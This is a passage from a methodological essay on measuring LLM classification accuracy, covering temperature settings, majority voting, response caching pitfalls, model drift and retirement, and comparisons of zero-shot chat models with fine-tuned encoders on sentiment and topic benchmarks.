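(1 - 1/2) / (1 - 1/3) = 3/4
```

Temperature zero raises the accuracy by 8.3 points although the model is the same. The variance of x rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The variance of a single run falls from 2/9 to 3/16, but the run now estimates 3/4 instead of 2/3, and adding questions won't correct that. The same shift would occur if x had the density 2x between 0 and 1. On a hard test, with x spread between 0 and 2/3, temperature zero would lower the accuracy from 1/3 to 1/4.

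A shift like this can reverse a ranking. On a two-label test at temperature 1, one model might have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always gets the same 65% of questions right and the rest wrong. The second model leads by five points on average. At temperature zero, the first scores 100% and the second still scores 65%.

### Which accuracy does the user want?

One reply to Miller is that testing at temperature zero measures a different quantity, which may be the one the user cares about. He allows for this by exempting studies whose purpose is to examine the model at the new temperature. If the company will file each report under the model's top label, it needs the 3/4 rather than the 2/3.

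Temperature zero seems right for classification. A company sorting incident reports has no reason to draw a label at random when it could take the most probable one. An evaluation of a chat assistant is different and should use sampling, because people who use the assistant at its default temperature get sampled replies. Even for classification, temperature zero does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 100 or 1,000 reports.

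If the model returns token probabilities and each label is one token, there is no need to choose a temperature. Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of its correct token, which gives the expected accuracy at temperature 1 without sampling noise. The same probabilities also give the accuracy at temperature zero, which is the share of questions where the correct label is the most probable.

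### What several samples add

Several samples of the same report allow a majority vote. With two labels, the chance that a vote of three is right is

```
x³ + 3x²(1 - x) = 3x² - 2x³
```

This raises an x of 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers an x of 0.4 to 0.35. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model gives more often, right or wrong. In Miller's second example, a vote of three would be right 70.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for one sample and 75% at temperature zero. With more samples, the vote's accuracy approaches 75%.

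For a one-token label, then, voting takes several calls to approximate what greedy decoding does in one. Voting is more useful when the model reasons first, because the vote estimates which label most lines of reasoning lead to. It is also the closest substitute for temperature zero when the temperature can't be set. With three labels a vote can end in a tie, so the company needs a rule for ties before it sees the results, such as sending tied reports to a person.

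Label frequencies also give a rough measure of uncertainty. If ten samples give "harm" seven times, the model's probability of "harm" is about 0.7, with a standard error of 0.14. Ten samples often miss rare disagreements. If the model departs from its usual label 5% of the time, all ten will agree in 60% of cases. Agreement doesn't show that the label is right. If the prompt omits the rule that slight injuries count, the model may label the forklift report "no harm" all ten times.

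The cost grows with the number of samples. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each report takes 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens (mostly hidden reasoning), one run over 1,000 reports costs $8 and five runs cost $40. Anthropic's batch service halves these costs. A prompt cache would save little, because output makes up three quarters of the cost. Google Cloud tells developers not to request several replies at once from Gemini 4, so each sample needs its own request.

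A small pilot can show whether repeats are worthwhile. If the model answers a question correctly with probability x, two sampled runs differ in correctness with probability 2x(1 − x), so half the share of such differences estimates E[x(1 − x)], the variance that repeats can remove. If the company finds differences on 4% of reports and an accuracy of 84%, the estimate is 0.02. That is 15% of the total variance of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, compared with two thirds in Miller's first example. Unlimited repeats would then lower the standard error on 1,000 reports only from 1.16 to 1.07 points, while labelling another 1,000 reports would lower it to 0.82.

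If a model classifies each of 1,000 reports five times, the five answers for each report are not independent of one another. Miller warns against pooling such answers and recommends averaging them for each question before computing the standard error. In his first example, pooling five samples per question would give a standard error of 0.71 points, when the true figure is 1.08.

### What a seed controls

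A seed fixes the random numbers that the sampler uses. To pick a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the probabilities. In the earlier example at temperature 1, a number below 0.665 selects "no", one between 0.665 and 0.910 selects "harm", and a higher one selects "The". The same seed and the same probabilities always give the same token.

The seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. If the random number is 0.664 and a rounding difference on the server lowers the probability of "no" to 0.663, the reply begins with "harm", even though "no" is still far more probable. At temperature zero the software draws no random number, so the seed has no effect. This is why Atil and colleagues got different replies even with both the seed and the temperature fixed.

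Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a reply when the seed is fixed, and warns that changing the model or another setting can change the reply. Repeated samples need different seeds, because a script that sends the same seed five times may get five copies of one reply and record them as a unanimous vote.

### What hosted models allowed in late 2026

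The table summarises the providers' documentation. It draws mainly on Anthropic's pages, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

| Model | Temperature | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Error unless left at the default | Yes, at effort "high" or below | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | As Opus 5 | No | Error for forced tool use |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | No | No token probabilities |
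| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes | Token probabilities only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored without an error | Not stated | Error for prefilling |
| Gemini 4 | Google says to remove it | No, the lowest level is "low" | Google says to remove prefilling |

"Effort" is a setting that tells a reasoning model roughly how much to reason. Some providers call it the thinking level.

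Anthropic has restricted temperature since at least Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, a non-default value returns an error on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and recent versions of its Python library no longer define the setting. The changes Anthropic lists for Opus 5.5 do not include restoring it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject temperature and prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts a temperature, since a note from November explains how non-default values affect the watermark in its text.

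Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, always reasons before it answers. Anthropic doesn't mention temperature in its release note for that model, so a researcher should send a test request to check whether temperature can be set before planning a study around the model.

Forced tool use was once a common way to get a label in a fixed format. A developer defined a "tool" with one field for the label and required the model to call it. Anthropic explains that on Fable 5.1, where reasoning is always on, a forced call would skip the reasoning. It suggests structured outputs for Opus 5.5, or a tool with a strict schema that the model may choose to call.

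OpenAI's limits matter less for simple classification, because users of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, can set the temperature and get token probabilities when reasoning effort is "none". A company can therefore use greedy decoding, label scoring or Miller's exact method with Luna, but none of these works with GPT-6 Astra.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that temperatures below 1.0 could cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex maths and reasoning. In July 2026, with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google began ignoring the temperature setting and announced that later generations would return an error if it was set. In its guide for moving to Gemini 4, Google tells developers to delete the setting but doesn't say what happens if they leave it in.

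To make replies more deterministic, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. This may help with borderline reports. For example, a rule that any injury counts as harm could raise the probability of "harm" for the sore wrist from 0.6 to 0.95, so sampling would return another label much less often. But the instruction doesn't control the sampler, and it changes the prompt being tested.

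Google has also released a model for choosing among categories, Gemini Decision 1. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, describes it as giving calibrated decisions without output tokens. That would avoid parsing and long reasoning texts, but Google's claim of calibration needs testing on the company's own reports.

Users who run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek-V3 on their own server have no such limits. They control the sampler, can read the token probabilities and can prefill the reply. A hosting service that offers the same model may restrict any of these.

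### When "temperature 0" has no effect

A paper can truthfully report that its script set the temperature to zero even though the setting had no effect. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting without returning an error, and its documented default is 1.0, so the labels may come from ordinary sampling. A program that passes requests to several providers could cause the same problem by deleting settings that one of them rejects.

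The setting can also stop working in an unchanged script. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent Gemini API requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Releasebot records a similar change on 1 December, from gemini-2.5-flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, which also ignores temperature. The model and decoding could therefore have changed partway through a study that ran from September to December, even though its code kept the same model name and "temperature 0".

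A researcher can test whether the temperature setting has any effect by sending a prompt with many equally good answers, such as a request for a random word, 20 times with temperature zero and 20 times without the setting. If both sets of replies are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect. Incident reports make a poor test because the model may give most of them the same label on every run, whatever the temperature.

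### Designs that still work

If the temperature can't be set, the company can take several samples per report and decide in advance how to score them. The average accuracy of single samples estimates how well one request would do, while the accuracy of the majority vote applies if the company pays for all the samples. A paper should state which of the two it reports. For a test set of 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one to ten samples per question would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points, again assuming that answers vary as much as in his first example.

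The effort level should be explicit and the same in every run. Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Opus 5.5 to "medium", so switching models changes the level if the script doesn't set it. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. For high-volume classification with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google recommends the lowest level, "minimal". On Opus 5, hidden reasoning counts toward the output limit, so a limit of 16 tokens would probably be too low.

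Structured outputs replace prefilling and forced tool use as a way of getting a valid label. The model can still return "harm" in one run and "no harm" in the next for the same text, since both labels fit the schema.

Open weights are the best choice if the study needs greedy decoding or exact probabilities. They also let researchers use batch-invariant kernels, which remove rounding differences between runs. But results from an open model are weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would label the same reports. A company that plans to use one of those models has to test it with the settings its provider allows.

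## What do saved responses make reproducible, and what can they hide?

A researcher who can't set a hosted model's temperature can still save every response it returns. Anyone with those responses can recompute the scores exactly, even after the host withdraws the model. But saved responses can also make a model look perfectly stable when the script has called it only once per text.

### From request to saved response

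A response cache sits between the script and the model and handles each request in four steps:

```
1. Compute a key from chosen parts of the request.
2. Look for that key in the store.
3. If it is there, return the saved response without calling the model.
4. If it is not, call the model, save the response under the key and return it.
```

The key is usually a hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from its input. Two different inputs almost never share a hash, even if they differ by only one character. For the forklift report, the input could be the model's name, the system prompt, the text of the report and the temperature. The first time the script makes this request, the cache is empty and the model replies "No harm." The second time, the cache returns "No harm." immediately and at no cost, even if the model would now reply differently.

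A prompt cache is a form of prefix caching, so it saves only computation on the start of the input, and the model still generates a new reply. Fang and colleagues advise keeping the opening of the system prompt identical in every request so that the host can reuse this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example in *Caching*, part of the documentation for its evaluation program Inspect. Of 13,175 input tokens, the host read 11,442 from its prompt cache and wrote 1,711 to it. Anthropic charges about 90% less than normal for cache reads and about 25% more for writes, so the input cost as much as roughly 3,300 ordinary tokens. The model also wrote 509 output tokens at the normal price.

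Some caches return a saved response when a new request merely resembles an old one. They turn each request into a vector and look for a saved request with a similar vector. This suits a help desk where many customers ask the same question in different words, but it's a poor choice for classification because similar texts may need different labels, such as "Driver complained of a sore wrist" and "Driver complained of a sore wrist last year, fine today".

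### What the key leaves out

If a change to a request doesn't change the cache key, the cache returns the old response. Inspect builds its key from the model's name and web address, all the messages, the generation settings, the available tools and the repeat number. Saved responses expire after a week unless the user chooses another period.

lmms-eval is a program that tests models on images and text. According to its documentation page *Response Cache*, each model has its own cache directory, and the cache key includes the task's name, the item's ID number, the main generation settings and a "task fingerprint", a hash of the task's configuration file. For generated replies, the key doesn't include the item's text. The same page describes an older cache that also separates models but otherwise uses only the task's name and the item's ID.

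Strands Agents' *Result Caching*, part of a toolkit for testing AI agents, has the simplest design. It stores each result using only the test case's name as the key.

Suppose the company has labelled its 100 incident reports with a cache switched on. It then makes one change and runs the script again, keeping the same report IDs and case names:

| Change | Inspect | lmms-eval | lmms-eval, older cache | Strands Agents |
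|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the text of a report | New call | Saved response | Saved response | Saved response |
| Add "Any injury, however slight, counts as harm" to the prompt | New call | New call | Saved response | Saved response |
| Raise the output limit | New call | New call | Saved response | Saved response |
| Switch to a model with another name | New call | New call | New call | Saved response |
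| The host points the same name to a new snapshot | Saved response, for up to a week | Saved response | Saved response | Saved response |

The first lmms-eval entry assumes that the reports are in a separate data file, so that correcting one leaves the configuration file unchanged.

The case name is a sufficient key for the use Strands Agents describes, which is running an agent once and then trying different scoring methods on the results. But it gives misleading results if the company uses it to compare prompts. Suppose the old prompt labels 80 of 100 reports correctly. The company adds the definition of harm and runs the script again, but the cache returns the same 100 responses. The score is still 80, so the company wrongly concludes that the definition makes no difference. If a substantial change to a prompt alters no responses, the cache is the first thing to check.

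A key can also include settings that don't affect the replies. The lmms-eval fingerprint covers the configuration file, so editing a scoring rule there would probably change the key and cause 100 new calls. The new score would then reflect both the new rule and any differences in the new replies. No key can include what the user can't see, such as the load on the server or new weights served under the same model name.

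### Five repeats of one response

Suppose the company wants to know how stable the classifier is, so it runs the 100 reports five times at temperature 1. The cache is on, and its key doesn't include the number of the repeat. These invented results show the number of correct labels:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs | 84 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 84 | 83.6 | 1.1 |
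| One run and four copies | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84.0 | 0 |

The second row shows zero because the model replied only once to each report and the cache returned that reply four more times, so the zero is not evidence that the model is stable. Pooling the 500 labels would also give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.7. Miller warns against such pooling even when each label is a separate sample.

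Copies spoil majority votes too. Let the model label the forklift report "harm" with probability 0.6 and "no harm" with probability 0.4. Five real samples would all agree only 9% of the time:

```
0.6^5 + 0.4^5 = 0.088
```

Five copies of a saved response always have the same label, and 40% of the time it is the wrong one, "no harm". A vote among five independent samples would return the correct label 68% of the time, while a vote among copies does so 60% of the time, the same as a single sample.

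Inspect avoids this by including the repeat number in the key, unless the user sets `per_epoch=False`. This protects only repeats within one evaluation. If the company runs the evaluation on Monday and again on Thursday with the cache on, the first repeat on Thursday has the same key as the first repeat on Monday, and so on for the others, so Inspect reuses Monday's labels.

As a different safeguard, the newer lmms-eval cache saves responses only to requests it classifies as deterministic, so a request with a temperature above zero always goes to the model. But hosted models often vary even at temperature zero. If Atil and colleagues had used this cache for their ten runs, they would have found perfect agreement on every question. The listed rules also seem to classify a request with no temperature as deterministic, although a model that does not accept a temperature setting may sample every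 reply.

The host's bill gives a simple check. Five repeats of 100 reports should produce 500 calls with 500 different response identifiers.

### Stale entries, saved errors and mixed prompts

Many model names are aliases that a host can point to a newer version. AISI gives the example of "gpt-5.5" and recommends a dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", so that moving to a new version also changes the cache key.

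A partly filled cache is worse than a stale one because it can mix labels from two models. Suppose a script is labelling 1,000 reports under an alias and crashes after 600. The host then moves the alias to a new snapshot. When the company restarts the script, it takes 600 labels from the cache and gets 400 from the new model. If the old snapshot is right 84% of the time and the new one 89%, the company will measure an accuracy of about 86%, which is wrong for both models. Expiry can produce the same mixture. If the company filled the cache over several days, the oldest entries expire first, and a run on the eighth day replaces only some of the labels.

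Prompts can mix in the same way if the cache key omits them. If the company revises its prompt and adds 50 reports to the original 100, the cache supplies labels from the old prompt for the first 100, while the model labels the other 50 with the new prompt. Strands Agents saves each case's input with its output, so comparing the two files would reveal a corrected report, though perhaps not a change to the agent's general instructions. The older lmms-eval cache doesn't allow this comparison because it saves only the item's ID and the response.

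Saved responses can also include errors. If the host is overloaded and the script saves an empty string, that report will count as invalid in every later run, and retrying will return the same empty string. The newer lmms-eval cache doesn't save missing or blank responses, but an error message such as "Service unavailable" would pass that check if the script mistook it for a reply.

Refusals and truncated replies are real model outputs, unlike errors of this kind, and deleting them would hide invalid outputs. A blank reply can also be real, because a reasoning model may use up its output limit on hidden text. A cache that skips blank replies calls the model again on the next run and keeps the first non-blank reply, so after several runs it will contain fewer invalid outputs than any single run produced. lmms-eval also writes a separate log of all model responses, which is better for counting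 failures.

### What a replay can check

With the raw responses saved, the company can test a strict parser and a lenient one on the same 100 replies without calling the model again. Any difference in the score then comes from the parser. The company can compare rules for handling invalid outputs in the same way.

This works only if the store contains the raw reply. A file that lists "no harm" doesn't show whether the model wrote "No harm." or "No harm to the rack, but the driver is hurt." Fang and colleagues recommend a detailed log and provide code for one. Their example records the provider, model, temperature, output limit, seed and full prompt of every request. However, it saves the extracted score and the model's reasoning rather than the raw reply, and its only timestamp is in the file name. A company that wants outsiders to check its parser should add the raw reply, the time of each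 call, the model identifier that the host returned and the reason the reply ended.

Other people also need a published copy of the responses, because a cache may be local and temporary. Inspect stores its cache by default in a folder for temporary files on the user's computer, and the entries expire after a week. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used GPT-4.1 to rate the hostility of 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries on a scale from 0 to 3. They published each tweet's rating with its ID number. Readers can therefore repeat the whole statistical analysis without calling a model, or lower the threshold from 2 to 1 to include milder insults. Twitter's terms prevented them from publishing the text of the tweets, so anyone who wants to rate the tweets again must first retrieve them.

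*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* argues that the problem is less new than it seems, because economists mostly use online services to collect or encode data, and they can curate the outputs like other research data. This approach works well for a file of labels if the claim is about those labels. It helps less if the claim is that a particular model can sort incident reports, because that claim also covers replies the model hasn't given yet.

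The company may not be able to publish the prompts. Fang and colleagues warn that logs can contain personal or copyrighted material, and incident reports often name injured people. The company could instead publish the report numbers, gold labels and raw replies without the reports. Outsiders could then check every score but couldn't send the reports to a model themselves.

### The same model months later

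According to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026), Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) ran the same labelling tasks on the same model over several months, and separately repeated one task many times and averaged the output. Both tests showed substantial variation, which affected the statistical significance of later analyses. Crowd workers also labelled texts in repeated rounds. The language models varied more between rounds than the crowd workers did, except for a locally installed Llama model, which varied less.

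Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this comparison uses several models but only one pool of workers. Several pools, or a few newly hired students each month, might vary just as much. The objection is fair against the claim that people are more stable than models, but it doesn't explain why one model's labels changed over the months. They also read the Llama result as evidence that the problem lies with proprietary models more than with language models in general.

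Repeating a task months later can reveal drift, a lasting change in the model's behaviour, only if the company knows how much the labels vary between runs on the same day. Suppose it labels 1,000 reports twice on one day in September and 20 labels differ. In December it runs them again under the same snapshot name, and 90 labels differ from the first September run. Ordinary variation would account for about 20, so something has probably changed, perhaps the weights, the hardware or the instructions that the host adds to each prompt. If the two September runs had also differed on 90 labels, the December result would not be evidence of drift. The company must turn the cache off for all three runs, because otherwise it would get the saved responses back and find no differences.

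Drift was a problem before chat models. Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of comments, has changed over time because its operator retrained it without disclosing the changes. Törnberg and Chueri therefore used its scores only to compare parties, not to measure whether politicians had become ruder. A stricter scorer could have produced an apparent rise in hostility even if the tweets had not changed. The company would face the same risk if it compared the share of "harm" reports in 2026 and 2027 using whatever model was current each year. Labelling both years with one fixed model avoids this. If that model is no longer available in 2027, relabelling some of the 2026 reports with the new one at least shows how far the two models differ.

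A dated model name doesn't fully rule out drift. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models change in ways that version identifiers don't capture. Such a change may explain why the hosted Gemini model changed some labels overnight under the same identifier, but so may ordinary variation.

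A re-run can't be expected to produce identical labels, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would count it as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, for example two standard deviations either side of the original mean. In three of their runs on political advertisements, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The mean is 0.5132 and the standard deviation 0.0011, so a new run would have to score between 0.5111 and 0.5153. They want similar margins for the share of changed labels, because F1 can stay stable even when the model makes different errors.

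This is a more realistic standard, but it makes unstable studies easier to confirm, since their margins are wider. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. And if the original runs were five copies of one saved response, the margin is zero, and almost any re-run that queries the model again will fail.

### Retired models

Eventually a re-run becomes impossible. OpenAI lists its models as active, deprecated (still working, but due to be shut down) or shut down. Dated snapshots, which careful researchers use, go through the same stages. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an email to OpenAI's customers, lists a GPT-4o mini snapshot from March 2025 and a GPT-4o snapshot from December 2024 among those due to shut down on 23 July 2026. That is about 16 and 19 months, respectively, after the dates in their names.

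Anthropic's models have similar lifetimes. According to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make, requests to Claude Sonnet 4 return an error after that date, which is 13 months after the date in the model's name. A code example in Inspect's documentation on caching still calls this model. After the cutoff, the example would work only for a user who had saved the response with no expiry date.

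Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. That is enough time to finish a run, but a journal's reviewers may take longer than that to request a new one. If they want results with a different prompt, the saved responses can't provide them, because they were generated with the old prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again one day. Another host may keep a model longer. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, has its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models, according to the technology blog Private DevOps.

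### Keeping the weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep the exact file for as long as they like, and may lose little accuracy by using it instead of a hosted model. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, compared five open models on a 32-gigabyte laptop with four hosted ones on 34 political-science tasks. On average, the best hosted model for each task beat the best local model by 0.015 F1, and a local model did at least as well on nine tasks. The difference was very small on tasks with few labels and short instructions (0.740 against 0.735) and grew to about 0.05 on the most complex ones. Labelling 500 texts took about 5 to 29 minutes, depending on the model.

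These averages are based on the winner in each group, which is known only after the results are in, so a researcher who must choose one model in advance will do somewhat worse. The hosted models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now have stronger successors. The benchmark shows that open models are accurate enough for many tasks, but it doesn't measure whether their labels are repeatable, because Hilbig ran every text only once per model, with the local models at a temperature of 0.1.

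Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes each one to any of several hosts. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences received the same label all 100 times. When the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, the labels never changed.

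One unusual label in 100 is enough to fail this test, so the 26% figure doesn't mean most labels were unreliable. More importantly, for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so telling OpenRouter to use a single host would have removed less than half of it. Open weights make a study repeatable only if the researcher also controls the computer and the software, and Rane's experiments show that even then the standard kernels can change some answers.

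The names of open models can be aliases too. One of Hilbig's models is named "gemma4:26b" in Ollama, a program for running models locally, and that name could later refer to a different file. Saving the file and its checksum (a hash of its contents) records which model the study used.

### An encoder trained on the chat model's labels

Törnberg and Chueri used a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, a commercial model, at temperature zero, but expected that it might not remain available. To make the study repeatable, they trained XLM-RoBERTa-large, an open multilingual encoder, on GPT-4.1's ratings, released the trained model and repeated the analysis with its predictions.

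The table shows odds ratios for severe hostility. A value of 1.15 means the odds are 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in the factor or, for parties, when they are in government.

| Factor | GPT-4.1 | Open encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Party in government | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| More populist party | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Stronger liberal democracy | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first three associations held up, although the rise over time shrank by more than a third on a logarithmic scale. The last was no longer distinguishable from no effect. Törnberg and Chueri attribute this to the encoder's lower accuracy. That is plausible, but the original interval, 0.72 to 0.98, already came close to 1, which would mean no effect.

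The encoder makes the measurement repeatable but doesn't confirm that it was right. If GPT-4.1 misses a certain kind of insult, an encoder trained on its ratings will probably miss it too. As an independent check, four people rated 1,195 tweets without seeing the model's scores. Törnberg and Chueri had chosen these tweets to include many borderline cases. At the threshold for severe hostility, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.65 on them. Törnberg and Chueri published the sample and the scoring rules, so researchers can test any new model against the same human ratings before using it in place of GPT-4.1.

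### The record of one run

Published guidelines agree on most of what a study should disclose, but they differ on transcripts. For *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues polled experts in two rounds, with 80 in the second, and kept the 14 items that more than two thirds of them wanted. Transcripts got too few votes and are only an optional extra, so a paper can complete the whole checklist without giving readers any responses to replay. Baltes and colleagues, writing for software engineering, do ask for interaction logs, and also for an open model as a baseline.

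This record covers the 14 items for an invented run of one of Hilbig's local models on the incident reports. The last three rows are additions that let a reader rule out the caching errors described above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Assign "harm", "no harm" or "no evidence" to 100 incident reports |
| Degree of automation | Fully automated |
| Model | Google's Gemma 4 31B, Ollama tag gemma4:31b-it-q4_K_M, downloaded 1 December 2026; checksum in the archive |
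| Access | Local, Ollama 0.19.0 on a 32-gigabyte Apple laptop; a separate request for each report |
| Settings | Temperature 0, output limit 10 tokens, reasoning off, three runs |
| Customisation | None |
| Memory between requests | None |
| Prompt | Exact text in the archive, with a marker where each report goes |
| System-wide instructions | The three labels, the rule that any injury counts as harm, and "Reply with one label only" |
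| Personal data | Names removed beforehand; no report left the laptop |
| Human validation | Two safety officers labelled all 100 reports separately and settled disagreements by discussion |
| Post-processing | Lower case, punctuation removed, exact match; invalid outputs count as wrong |
| Code | Scripts for the requests, the parser and the scores in the archive |
| Competing interests | The company paid for the test and will use the classifier; no support from Google |
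| Raw responses | All 300, each with its report number, run number and time |
| Cache | Off during all three runs |
| Stability | Number of reports whose label differed between runs, with their report numbers |

A reader can check the cache entry against the timestamps of the raw responses. Three real runs of 100 responses each produce 300 different timestamps. If the runs are copies of a single run, either the same 100 timestamps each appear three times, or the timestamps show responses arriving faster than a laptop could have generated them.

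## Do zero-shot chat models classify as well as fine-tuned encoders?

On sentiment and basic emotions, the best chat models of 2026 do about as well as encoders fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled texts. Fine-tuned encoders usually do better when the labels follow special rules, when there are hundreds of labels, or when tens of thousands of labelled texts are available. They are also usually faster and cheaper to run, but small chat models are now cheap enough that the cost difference matters only at very large volumes.

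### The first results, in 2023 and 2024

The early studies seemed to disagree. Gilardi and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT labelled tweets more accurately in four of five tasks. Bucher and Martini (2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning. In their study, small models fine-tuned for each task beat zero-shot GPT-4 and Claude on every task, according to *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026).

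Both results can be true. A crowd worker usually gets a page of instructions, much like a zero-shot chat model. A fine-tuned encoder is trained on hundreds or thousands of texts with their gold labels, so it can learn annotators' habits that the instructions don't mention.

Other researchers in those years reached the same conclusion as Bucher and Martini. Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks and found it below the best specialised models, with the largest losses on the hardest tasks. Meinert and Koufakou compared a zero-shot Llama model with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on several emotion datasets. RoBERTa performed better, and adding labelled examples to Llama's prompt closed the gap on only some datasets. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Claude models of that time have much stronger successors, and later studies have found that the gap closed on some kinds of task but not others.

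### Sentiment and emotion

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four well-known English benchmarks. The chat models ran at temperature zero with prompts that listed the labels and asked for exactly one, while the encoders were fine-tuned on each benchmark's training data. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Claude had a macro-F1 of 96.5% and GPT-4o 96.1%. RoBERTa, the best encoder, reached 94.8% after training on 25,000 reviews.

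On SST-2, which sets the same task for short phrases, the encoders scored higher than the zero-shot chat models. BERT, trained on 47,144 phrases, scored 94.4%, against 91.8% for Claude and 87.0% for GPT-4o. With labelled examples in the prompt, Claude also scored 94.4%. A phrase taken out of its review may have no clear sentiment, so the examples probably helped by showing how the annotators had labelled such phrases.

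In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) had nine chat models rate parliamentary speeches in Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and English as positive, neutral or negative. They wrote the instructions in English, set the temperature to zero and required the models to answer with a digit. Only two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small DeepSeek model, consistently did worse than an encoder fine-tuned on 13,000 examples.

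Newer models have since replaced all of these. In October 2026, *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tested current models on Nepali sentences from tweets by politicians and journalists. The dataset includes only the 3,189 sentences that two annotators had placed in the same one of three classes, which makes the test easier by removing many borderline cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 89.1%. The best encoder, NepBERTa, scored 87.7% after training on 2,235 sentences, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

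On a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude scored 83.8% and the best encoder 73.4%. Nearly all of this lead comes from rare labels, since Claude and NepBERTa had almost the same accuracy (86.2% and 86.3%). The training data contained only 14 sentences whose sole label was "strongly negative", too few for an encoder to learn from. Another chat model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 70.5%, which is lower than the best encoder.

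Piccolo and colleagues tested late-2026 models on a larger scale. They had GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, sort social media texts into joy, sadness, anger and fear. They used four prompt wordings and ten datasets in five languages. Luna averaged 70.6%, and a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on each dataset's training texts averaged 71.7%. The test sets are too small to rule out a true gap of four or five points.

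This average combines large differences in both directions. On BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, Luna scored 85.4% and the encoder 71.2%. On GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts, the encoder scored 77.8% and Luna 56.3%. GoEmotions has 24,802 training texts, while each of the other nine datasets has between 1,300 and 4,300, so the amount of training data may explain the encoder's lead there. Dataset size can't explain the result on BRIGHTER, because two Italian datasets of about the same size as BRIGHTER showed a difference of only one point. For a dataset outside the study, Piccolo and colleagues estimate that the result could plausibly range from 24 points in the encoder's favour to 21 points in Luna's.

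Whether a chat model beats fine-tuned encoders can also depend on the chat model. In the anxiety test by Huynh and Pham, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846, ahead of the fine-tuned encoders MentalBERT (0.831) and BERT (0.824), while GPT-5.6 Luna came last with 0.806. Luna's many unreadable replies may account for its whole deficit. Deleting the names of the conditions from the posts lowered BERT's score by 13 points and Luna's by 8.6, so BERT had relied more on those words.

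### Topics, genres and specialist labels

Encoders are harder to beat when the boundaries between labels are a matter of definition. AG News sorts articles into four topics, including business and technology. An article about a technology company's profits could belong to either, and an encoder can learn from the training data which one the benchmark's makers preferred. In the test by Valdes Gonzalez, all three encoders scored between 94% and 95% after training on 120,000 articles, while Claude scored 91.4% and GPT-4o 87.9%. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories and 560,000 training texts, BERT scored 99.4%, Claude 98.8% and GPT-4o 96.1%. Adding labelled examples to the prompt slightly lowered Claude's score on both datasets.

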